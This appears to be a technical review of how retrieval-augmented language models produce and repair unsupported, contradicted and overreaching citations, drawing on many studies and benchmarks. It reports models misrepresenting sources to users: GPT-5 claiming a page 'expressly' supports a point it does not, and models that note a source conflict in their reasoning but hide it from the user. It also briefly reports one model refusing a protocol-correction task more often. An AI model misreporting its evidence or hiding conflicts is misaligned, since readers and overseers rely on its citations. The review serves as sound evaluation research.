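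Deletion suits a claim that the answer doesn't need and that a further search hasn't supported. It is also the easiest repair to overuse. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting every claim that a verifier rejected removed the most unsupported content, but it kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Much of the deleted text was probably fine, because only 40% of the rejected claims that could be compared with human annotations overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. One rejected claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, whereas splitting the claim in two would have kept the prison term.

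Declining to answer is right when the missing fact is the answer itself. But declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose all the answers that the model gets right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and declined when the predicted risk exceeded a chosen level. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

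Fine-tuning a small Mistral model to decline made it decline less often on MuSiQue. The training set had 2,000 examples, and the answer was changed to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model declined 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8%, and gave wrong answers 74.8% of the time, up from 59.4%.

Repairs made after writing have limited benefits. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small research agent, tested dropping, revising and reattaching citations. All three made the drafts more faithful by about the same amount, but none increased the amount of trustworthy content, because each lost citations. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that retrieval was the main influence on citation quality, whether the model cited while writing or afterwards.

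### RARR and its successors

An early method for repairing finished text combines searching and editing. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, designed it to work on the output of any language model:

1. A language model reads the text and writes questions covering everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. The system runs a web search for each question, takes five pages, cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one.
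3. The model works out what answer the text implies to the question and what answer the snippet implies. If they don't disagree, the text stands.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the snippet, changing as little as possible. The system rejects very large edits.
5. The system selects up to five snippets that best cover the questions and presents them as evidence.

In one example used to instruct the model, a text states that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives the interval as about two hours, and the model changes only the 45-minute figure.

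Gao and colleagues scored both attribution, the percentage of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and preservation of the original. Attribution alone is easy to cheat on, since an editor could replace the whole text with a retrieved document and score 100%. For an original x and a revision y, they defined preservation as

P(x, y) = I × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

where I is 1 if the revision completely keeps the original intent and 0 otherwise, and Lev is the number of single-character edits between the two texts.

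On answers to factual questions, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the intent in 90.0% of cases. EFEC, an earlier editor, reached 48.3% attribution but kept the intent in only 16.0% of cases, often because it cut the passage down to a sentence.

So more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR finished. One reason is that step 3 checks only whether the evidence disagrees with the claim. If the best snippet doesn't address a claim, RARR keeps the claim even though nothing supports it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute and that some of these are hallucinations. RARR is therefore better at correcting contradicted claims and finding sources for sound ones than at dealing with claims that have no evidence.

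In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to fix a different weakness, which is that RARR's questions can miss facts or go off topic. Their system, FIDES, splits the answer into small facts, replaces pronouns with names, and searches for each fact directly. It then edits the answer where it conflicts with the evidence and groups the evidence by sentence. With GPT-3.5-turbo on one set of factual questions, FIDES scored 0.714 and RARR scored 0.534 on a combined measure of how complete and precise the evidence was.

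### Searching for support after the claim is written

Using the claim itself as the search query can hide contradicting evidence, which those scores don't capture. Gao and colleagues tried it with the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." The search found an article that supported the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. Whichever article is right, the first search didn't reveal the disagreement. It also got the better score, because text that already agrees with its evidence needs no editing. RARR's scoring counts a claim as attributed if any source supports it, even if others contradict it.

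Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much the wording of a search can bias the results. For each of 500 claims, a model wrote one passage supporting the claim and one refuting it, and a fact-checking system used each passage as its search text. On average, only 42% of the documents found by either search were found by both. But the final verdicts changed little, which suggests that a biased search doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion.

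With agents that choose their own searches, the damage can be much larger. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented people and events, with equal numbers of documents supporting the right answer and a wrong one. In some runs the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points, and it became far less likely to retrieve any document against the guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. (The search matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name would favor documents that mention it, even if the model wasn't looking for agreement.)

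Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading answer had mixed results. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents and became 10.5 points less accurate. Searching with a neutral question seems a safer default. Any new passages should then go through the contradiction test before any is cited.

### Should the model add what it remembers?

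The argument for letting models add facts from memory is that retrieved passages often leave out facts the reader needs. In the medical study, the passages covered only 40.7% of the essential facts. When they lacked evidence for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact in 46.7% of cases without retrieval but only 39.4% with it, so the passages seem to have led it to omit useful material. A strict rule against unsourced claims would probably make such answers even less complete.

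The main objection to unlinked claims is that "a reader cannot tell a grounded sentence from an invented one," as Mulakkayala and colleagues write. This matters because additions from memory are often wrong. In the hand-labelled test with insufficient context, about four in five of the answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave were wrong. GPT-4o was right more often than wrong, but not often enough to rely on for medical advice.

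A label such as "background knowledge, not from the sources" is a reasonable compromise. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend showing readers which parts of a revised text remain unattributed, so that they don't assume the evidence covers all of it. Readers can use the label to see which claims to check, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true. It therefore suits helpful context in an answer whose main claims have sources. If the unsourced claim is a drug dose or a court deadline, the system should search again or decline to answer.

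### Hard cases

**Common knowledge.** RARR struggled to find a source for "Video games require electricity", because hardly anyone writes a page to say so. The search returned pages on related subjects, and citing one of those would be an overreach. It is better to leave such a claim uncited and not count it as a failure. The boundary is subjective, but one workable test is whether someone in the intended audience might want to look the claim up. For example, a ferry passenger might well want to check the crossing time, so a claim about it should have a source.

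**Arithmetic on cited figures.** If P3 gives an adult single as 6 euros, then "two adult singles cost 12 euros" follows from P3. Without a citation, this is an unlinked claim with evidence, and citing P3 and showing the sum repairs it. "A return costs 12 euros" also doubles the single fare, but it assumes that the ferry has no separate return fare. P3 doesn't establish that, so citing it would be an overreach.

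A claim that information is missing from the retrieved documents can be true even though no single passage entails it. In the ferry example, "The retrieved pages don't give a crossing time" is true, but the standard tests would label it unlinked. A checker has to compare such a claim with all the retrieved passages, and the claim has to be limited to them. "No crossing time has been published" goes too far, because the search may have missed it. An exception for these claims matters most when a system declines to answer, because a filter that deleted every uncited claim would also delete the sentence telling the reader that no answer was found.

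## Contradicted claims: statements the source denies

An unlinked claim may turn out to be true once someone finds a source for it, but a contradicted claim can't be true if the retrieved passage is. Sometimes the passage is wrong. Hajji and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly dates Google's founding to 1998 but contradicts its source, which dates it to 2001.

### Forms of contradiction

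A small change can turn a supported claim into a contradicted one. These examples are invented.

| Change | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number or date | The pier opened in 1987 | The pier opened in 1978 |
| Swapped entity | Anna Berg is the harbor master | Karin Lund is the harbor master |
| Lost negation | The ferry does not carry cars | The ferry carries cars |
| Reversed direction | Fares fell in 2025 | Fares rose in 2025 |
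| Dropped condition | Dogs travel free only if muzzled | All dogs travel free |

The dog example depends on the word "only". If the passage read "Muzzled dogs travel free", it would not give the fare for other dogs, so the claim would be a citation overreach. The swapped name is a contradiction only because a harbor has one harbor master. If the passage named Berg as a sponsor of the harbor, Lund could be a sponsor too.

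Two statements can also differ without conflicting if they concern different times or places, or use different definitions. A drug may need a prescription in one country and not in another, and a city has far more residents if the count includes its suburbs. In an example from Walters, Chen and Toni's *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly confirmed in August 2026 that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, citing an old article on the company's site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The old article doesn't contradict a newer page that names Lores, because each was correct when published. But the model's answer is about August, so the newer page contradicts it and the old article doesn't support it.

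*FIDES* (2026), which is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' system of the same name, offers a practical test for conflicts with common knowledge. Someone who reads only the passage must give a different answer from someone who relies only on general knowledge. Even among passages edited to create a conflict, 18% of rejections occurred because it was unclear whether there was one.

### How models come to contradict their sources

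The simplest cause is misreading, such as when a model takes a departure time from the wrong column of a timetable. A model can also mix up two passages. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on stored facts that had since changed. The models could always read the updated fact, but when an obsolete version of it replaced an unrelated statement, both models made more errors, and every new error repeated the obsolete value.

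The third cause is the model's memory overriding the text. In an example from Shi, Han and colleagues' *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA answers "Two", which was correct until 2022. A model that miscounted the list could give the same answer, so researchers also ask the question without the document to identify the cause.

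### Documents that conflict with memory

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates, first without a document and then with one. They left some documents correct and altered others by multiplying numbers by factors of 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, or replacing names with similar, invented or absurd ones. The table covers four of the models, and only cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both.

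| Model | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept memory | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

Models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was correct. They kept a correct answer much more often when the document was wrong, partly because some of the altered values were implausible. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted 30 mg from the correct document and 45 mg from an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer if they had assigned a high probability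 to their own.

The remaining answers matched neither the model's memory nor the document. When the document was correct, these made up 5.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 16.6% of Llama-3's, which is consistent with misreading. None of the figures can be used to estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues inserted far more errors than a normal search would return.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They used only questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except one made up of openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three. So newer models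 have the same weakness, at least when the error is plausible.

In both experiments the researchers gave the model the document, whereas Walters and colleagues instead made models find it. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as football transfers and revised drug labels, so that the current page was right and the model's memory was probably out of date. They gave seven model setups the same ten search results for each question. The share of graded answers that cited a page contradicting them ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 9.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

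Many of these models answered from the short snippets in the search results without opening a page. Such answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. In a separate test on 50 claims about athletes' clubs, Gemma-4-31B endorsed the old club 14 times when it had to search, without opening a page in any of those cases. It never endorsed the old club when the prompt included the right page.

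Qwen3-8B still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases when given the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated which club the model favored at each layer of its network. In the failed cases, the current club led early in the upper layers, and the old one overtook it in the last few. The model's memory may have overridden the text, or the model may have followed the prompt, which also asserted the old club. The result therefore isn't clean evidence about memory.

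### Finding evidence and using it

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They took 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles. They split these into 35,046 smaller questions, or "facets", and retrieved five passages for each. GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered every facet from the passages alone, from both the passages and memory, and from memory alone.

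Elchafei and colleagues labelled each facet by comparing the answers. They called the evidence "overridden" if the search had found relevant passages, but the model failed when restricted to them and succeeded when it could use its memory. If the search had found nothing relevant, they called it an evidence failure. Overriding was about four times as common as evidence failure on the medical questions (28.4% of facets against 7.0%) and seven times as common on HotpotQA (42.3% against 5.8%). They conclude that errors in RAG depend less on the accuracy of retrieval than on how models use the evidence.

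The ratios are probably too high. All three models used the same retriever and facets, so a measure of retrieval alone shouldn't vary much between them, but the rate of evidence failure on the medical questions was 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 20.6% for Gemini.

The "overridden" label also doesn't require a contradiction. In the paper's example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The model gives no answer when restricted to the passages. When it can also use its memory, it correctly names Billy Vessels, but the passages barely support that answer. This is an unlinked claim from memory, and the model did not ignore evidence that would have settled the question.

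The general conclusion still seems right. Walters and colleagues made sure the current page was always among the ten results, and the models still gave outdated answers, so better retrieval couldn't have prevented those errors.

### Rewriting and regenerating

If the passage is reliable, the most direct repair is to rewrite the claim to match it. In the ferry example, the system changes the last departure from 18:30 to 17:30 and keeps the citation. It also has to check any statements that depend on the claim. If the answer adds that a traveler who finishes work at six can catch the last boat, correcting only the time leaves that bad advice in place.

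When an error runs through the whole answer, it is better to regenerate the answer with the passage in context. In the test on athletes' clubs, Gemma's 14 errors disappeared once it had the page. In longer searches, the question can end up far from the evidence. Walters and colleagues tried repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened, which fixed 41 of 157 failed checks, a useful gain that still left almost three quarters of the failures.

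### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed changing how the model picks its words. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding computes the scores twice, with and without the retrieved passage, and combines them:

p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | c, x) − α × logit(y | x)]

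Here y is the next token, c is the passage, and x is the question together with the answer so far. The subtraction favors tokens that the passage makes more likely and penalizes those the model would have chosen without it. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

With α = 1, the formula amounts to squaring each token's probability with the passage, dividing by its probability without the passage, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In an example with invented probabilities, the model is choosing how many World Cups Argentina has won. Before rescaling, "Two" scores 0.5² / 0.8 = 0.31, "Three" scores 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6, and "Four" scores 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1.

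| Answer | Without passage | With passage (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 50% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

The passage had raised "Three" from 10% to 40%, which wasn't enough to beat "Two". The adjustment amplifies that rise until "Three" wins.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name or other entity and counts the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%. The method needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that it also doubles the computation.

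More seriously, the formula boosts the passage even when the passage is wrong. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) objects that following the passage so directly makes the model more likely to be misled when the context is unreliable. NQ-Swap can't reveal this problem because it rewards a model for repeating a false answer, which ClashEval would count as an error. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) also treats adopting a fabricated answer as good "contextual adherence", and recommends small models partly on that basis. Readers need to know which behavior each benchmark rewards before comparing such scores.

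### When the source is out of date

A real source can be wrong because it is out of date. For four decades, US courts deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws under a doctrine known as *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, so an article that described the law accurately in 2020 now supports a false claim about current law.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They gave models an outdated document and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without one. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, which is a common way to prevent contradicted claims, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

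More capable models are also vulnerable. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after being given one outdated document. Models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so they can use evidence, but they have trouble recognizing when it no longer applies.

Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 reversals and changed only the date of the question, so that the same old document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Dates alone made little difference. But when the prompt included the date on which the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-70B in 47. Smaller models improved less. Systems should therefore store the date a document ceased to apply, when available, as well as its publication date. Ranking newer documents higher also reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but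 incorrect dates could push the outdated document to the top.

### Should an answer always follow its source?

The argument for always following the source is that readers can check the answer and, if the source is wrong, trace the error to it. *ClashEval* supports this policy when the documents are good. Models that answered wrongly from memory gave the right answer 79–90% of the time when given a correct document.

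A strict rule that answers must match their sources can mislead readers. A model following it would repeat a withdrawn medical recommendation even if it could have recognized the advice as outdated, and the citation would make the advice look more trustworthy. A cautious designer should assume that most readers don't open the links when an answer looks reasonable. Letting the model silently overrule the source isn't a good alternative, because readers who check the citation will find that it contradicts the claim and won't know which to believe.

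A better policy is to report the source's claim and flag the doubt. For the example from Hajji and colleagues, the answer could be "The retrieved page gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but that may be an error for 1998." The passage supports the first half, but the suggested correction comes from memory. It is therefore an unlinked claim, and the system should search for a source that confirms or refutes it.

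Models don't reliably tell users about a conflict on their own. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses did. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. Some responses flagged the conflict and still adopted the false answer.

Luo and colleagues also tested more realistic requests. In one, a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds and supplies a document that recommends draining the wrong part of the chest. Across such tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to comply and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The models flagged the least plausible documents in nearly all responses, but flagged the most plausible ones in only about a quarter. The models had no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), so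 an explicit instruction to report conflicts might improve these rates.

### When two retrieved sources disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) and *ReCon* (2026) both distinguish disagreement between retrieved documents from conflict with a model's memory. When documents disagree, the reader can inspect the evidence on each side, so the answer should normally show both sides. The benchmark in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) takes a similar approach to history and other disputed subjects, though it tests only what models remember. Each item has two independently supported accounts, and neither counts as the only correct one.

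Silently choosing one source would be risky even if models were good at it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found that hiding the documents' web addresses lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, which suggests the models relied more on where a document came from than on its content. A familiar publisher is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't show which of two pages is right about a particular fact.

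How to present the disagreement depends on its cause. If one document replaces another, the answer should lead with the current information and mention the older version only if it helps. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* recommends marking superseded facts as inactive while keeping a record of where they came from. If two figures use different definitions, the answer should explain the definitions, because the figures may not contradict each other.

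Sometimes two documents conflict and nothing in them shows which is right. For example, a ferry operator's timetable may give the last departure as 17:30, while an undated notice from the harbor gives 17:00. The answer can report both times and cite the source for each, so that both claims are supported. A traveler who sees both can then arrive in time for the earlier one.

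## Citation overreach: the source is on topic but does not establish the claim

Unlike a contradicted claim, an overreaching claim can be true at the same time as the passage it cites. The claim that bicycles travel free on the ferry was one example, but a claim can go beyond its source in several other ways.

### Forms of overreach

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected the claims used below about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, and about healthy habits from summaries by LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. The court ruling example comes from *Is this Citation on Point?*, where Verma (2026) deliberately changed the page number in a genuine citation. The other examples are invented, and all are shortened.

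| Form | Cited passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Over 26 weeks, two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is a safe and effective treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Greater certainty | The bridge may reopen in May | The bridge will reopen in May |
| Cause from correlation | After gestational diabetes, women with more healthy habits had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Each healthy habit lowers the risk |
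| Trial result turned into a general rule | At one hospital, text reminders reduced missed appointments | Hospitals should send text reminders |
| Old fact given as current | A 2019 report puts the town's population at 8,000 | The town has 8,000 residents |
| Half of a compound claim | The museum opened in 1962 | The museum opened in 1962 and is the largest in the region |
| Right document, wrong passage | A page of a ruling about competition between casinos | The legal rule that the ruling sets out on another page |

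In the last case, the claim may be exactly right and only the page number wrong. In the others, the claim goes further than the passage. One sentence can do this in several ways at once. The dulaglutide claim, for example, omits the doses and the time limit and adds safety, which the original conclusion didn't mention.

An old fact given as current counts as an overreach only if no newer retrieved page contradicts it.

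### Why a quick look at the source misses it

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a reader can reject an invented court case as soon as a search fails to find it. An overreaching citation passes that check because the link opens and the page is about the right subject. To catch it, the reader has to understand the source, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. For this reason, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes such errors as potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

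Citation overreach is often an omission, which makes it harder to see than a contradiction. A reader who checks a contradicted departure time against the source finds two different times. But nothing in an answer that has dropped "may" or "over 26 weeks" prompts the reader to look for the missing words.

Careless citations also easily escape notice when a claim is familiar, or when it is broad and rests on a long list of references, according to *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, which proposes stricter reference checks at journals. Unquantified scientific claims add to the problem. "Children like sweets", for example, could mean some, most or all children. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret such sentences differently, so a reader may not notice that a claim has become broader than its source.

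A small test for *OpenBioRQ* may show how often readers miss these errors. Someone without medical training compared 50 claims with the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited, and marked six papers as not supporting their claims. Given the same papers, Claude Opus 4.7 marked 11 and GLM-5.1 marked 18. Either the models were too strict, or the reader accepted papers because they were on the right topic. Only medical experts could settle which, and they haven't yet judged the sample.

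### Misgrounded legal answers

Law is a good place to study overreach because lawyers have a professional duty to check that their sources support what they write. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three research tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The vendors had made strong promises, such as LexisNexis's advertisement of "hallucination-free" linked citations.

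In the study, an answer is misgrounded if it is correct but misinterprets the source it cites or cites one that doesn't apply. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false or misgrounded. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly cited answers to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool did so for 42%.

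These rates combine false answers with misgrounded ones, so they aren't rates of overreach. "Misgrounded" is also broader than overreach. The study's example of a misgrounded answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. Under the four tests, that source is unrelated and the claim is unlinked. An answer that cites a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction would also be misgrounded, even if the ruling's text matched the answer word for word.

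In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a later case that describes *Casey*, rather than to *Casey* itself. No court has overturned the later case, and Lexis displayed its symbol for a case in good standing beside the link. A lawyer who checked only whether the cited case was still valid would have found nothing wrong.

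Those products have changed since 2024. Verma's test uses newer models, but as citation checkers rather than research tools. Verma took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, assumed they were sound, and planted three kinds of error. Fourteen model configurations then checked each passage against the text of the cited case or page to judge whether the source supported the point. The table gives the lowest and highest share of planted errors that any configuration caught.

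| Planted error | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 94.8–99.8% | 93.0–100% |
| Another case cited nearby | 73.6–93.0% | Not tested |
| The wrong page of the right case | 36.5–60.6% | 51.5–82.7% |

The models caught fewer wrong sources when the source was closer to the right subject. In the casino example, the brief's point of law is that a court must read a company's statements in context, but the substituted page describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and supported its verdict with a sentence about context that isn't on it. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" made the point, so a lawyer who relied on its explanations would be worse off than one who had none.

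When Verma gave the models stricter instructions to look for the quoted words and ignore mere similarity of topic, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 77.9% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.2%. But it also rejected 36.4% of the sound citations, up from 11.9%. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 5.1% of sound citations but caught about half of the wrong pages. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes another test on legal briefs in which the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

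Planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones, and some may not be errors, because a neighboring page can also support the same point. On a small sample, three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time. The gap between the first row and the last is still too wide for mislabelling to explain.

### Biomedical papers that exist but don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* treats whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim as separate questions, which are easy to confuse when the link works. Three models with search tools (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) produced 4,863 citations while answering open biomedical questions. Only about 35, or 0.7%, pointed to papers or trials that didn't exist.

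GLM-5.1 then rated 4,649 of the real citations using each source's title and abstract. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. The first percentage measures roughly what other researchers call citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims.

*OpenBioRQ* treats the 15.9% as its main result and calls these "wrong-paper" citations, but not all of them are overreaches. In one, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real paper about eyes that doesn't mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the claim was unlinked because the source was unrelated.

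Most of the overreach is probably in the 46.7% of citations judged partial, which get much less attention. That figure is also less reliable. Opus 4.7 judged only 28.1% of citations partial. When a judge applied a strict yes-or-no test to 25 of the partial cases, 10 became "no". The reasons that counted against a paper included studying the wrong population or pointing in the wrong direction, though pointing in the wrong direction sounds more like contradiction than partial support. Judging from abstracts may also have made some citations look weaker than they were, because the supporting detail can be in the body of a paper. A check of 149 citations against full texts found almost the same share of wrong papers, 16.1%, but it doesn't show how many partial verdicts would change.

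The benchmark's reference answers, which a language model wrote, had the same problem. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but about 74% didn't support the claims attached to them. Model-written answers therefore need their citations checked before they are used as a standard for citations.

### Six labels and claim normalization

A single "partial" category is too crude for deciding what to fix. *Understanding before verifying* uses six labels for citations between scientific papers and assigns each citation the first label that fits. The last column gives the nearest equivalent under the four tests.

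| Label | Relation between paper and claim | Severity | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The paper is on another topic | Major error | Unlinked |
| Peripheral | The topic is related, but the paper doesn't discuss the claim | Major error | Overreach |
| Misreported | The paper discusses the claim, but the citing text gets a value or an interpretation wrong | Major error | Often contradicted |
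| Contradicted | The paper states the opposite | Major error | Contradicted |
| Partially supported | The paper gives the claim some support, but the claim is too broad or too strong | Minor error | Overreach |
| Accurate | The paper fully supports the claim | No error | Supported |

Dividing overreach into "peripheral" and "partially supported" is useful because a writer can usually narrow a partially supported claim to what the paper shows, but can't do so when the paper is peripheral. The severity grades are less convincing outside academic writing. The dulaglutide claim would probably count as a minor error, since a trial did find a benefit, but a doctor who relied on the claim could prescribe the drug to the wrong patient.

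The method built around these labels, claim normalization, rewrites a claim before anyone looks for evidence. Suppose a paper contains the invented sentence "Remote work has spread quickly, and Lee (2021) found that it lowers office rents and shortens leases [4], which may explain the vacancies in our city." A language model rewrites it in three steps:

1. It keeps only the part that reference 4 is meant to support. This removes the spread of remote work and the vacancies, and replaces "it" with "remote work".
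2. It makes the cited study the subject, because models sometimes fail to connect a name and year with the paper in front of them.
3. It puts everything that remains into one sentence with the parts clearly joined: "The study found that remote work lowers office rents and shortens leases."

The third step keeps the parts of an answer together, rather than splitting them into single claims, so that the search for evidence covers every part.

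GPT-5-mini then reads the whole cited paper and selects up to ten relevant sentences, a program matches these to the original text, and a classifier labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. To test the method, three experts labelled 1,444 citations in library and information science. Macro F1, the measure used, averages the F1 scores for the three categories so that the many accurate citations don't hide poor results on the rest.

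Normalization improved the best score of each of the 18 classifiers. The average rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for smaller models trained on the task, and from 0.47 to 0.56 for general language models. Most of the benefit came from better evidence. GPT-5-mini found 50% of the sentences the experts had chosen when the query was the original claim, and 64% when it was the normalized claim. The classifiers then did as well with its selection as with the experts'. With weaker retrieval from the full paper, they did no better than with the abstract alone.

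The top automated score was only 0.69, on 144 test citations from a single field. The experiments also merged the six labels into the three grades of severity, so they don't show whether a model can tell a peripheral paper from one that contradicts the claim.

The first step is risky for grounded answers because it removes the citing author's own additions, including generalizations, on the assumption that the reference was never meant to cover them. That assumption is reasonable when a scholar cites a finding and then comments on it. But if a chatbot writes "The trial succeeded, so the drug works for everyone" with one citation at the end, readers will assume the source covers the whole sentence. A checker that trimmed the second half would delete the overreach before testing for it.

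### Summaries broader than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee studied a source of much of this excess. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They then checked whether each summary dropped a quantity or a reference to a particular group, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

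The table shows how often four of the models introduced such a change when summarizing 100 medical abstracts. In the second column, the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this. Reducing the randomness of the model's output is a better-supported remedy. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a typical one.

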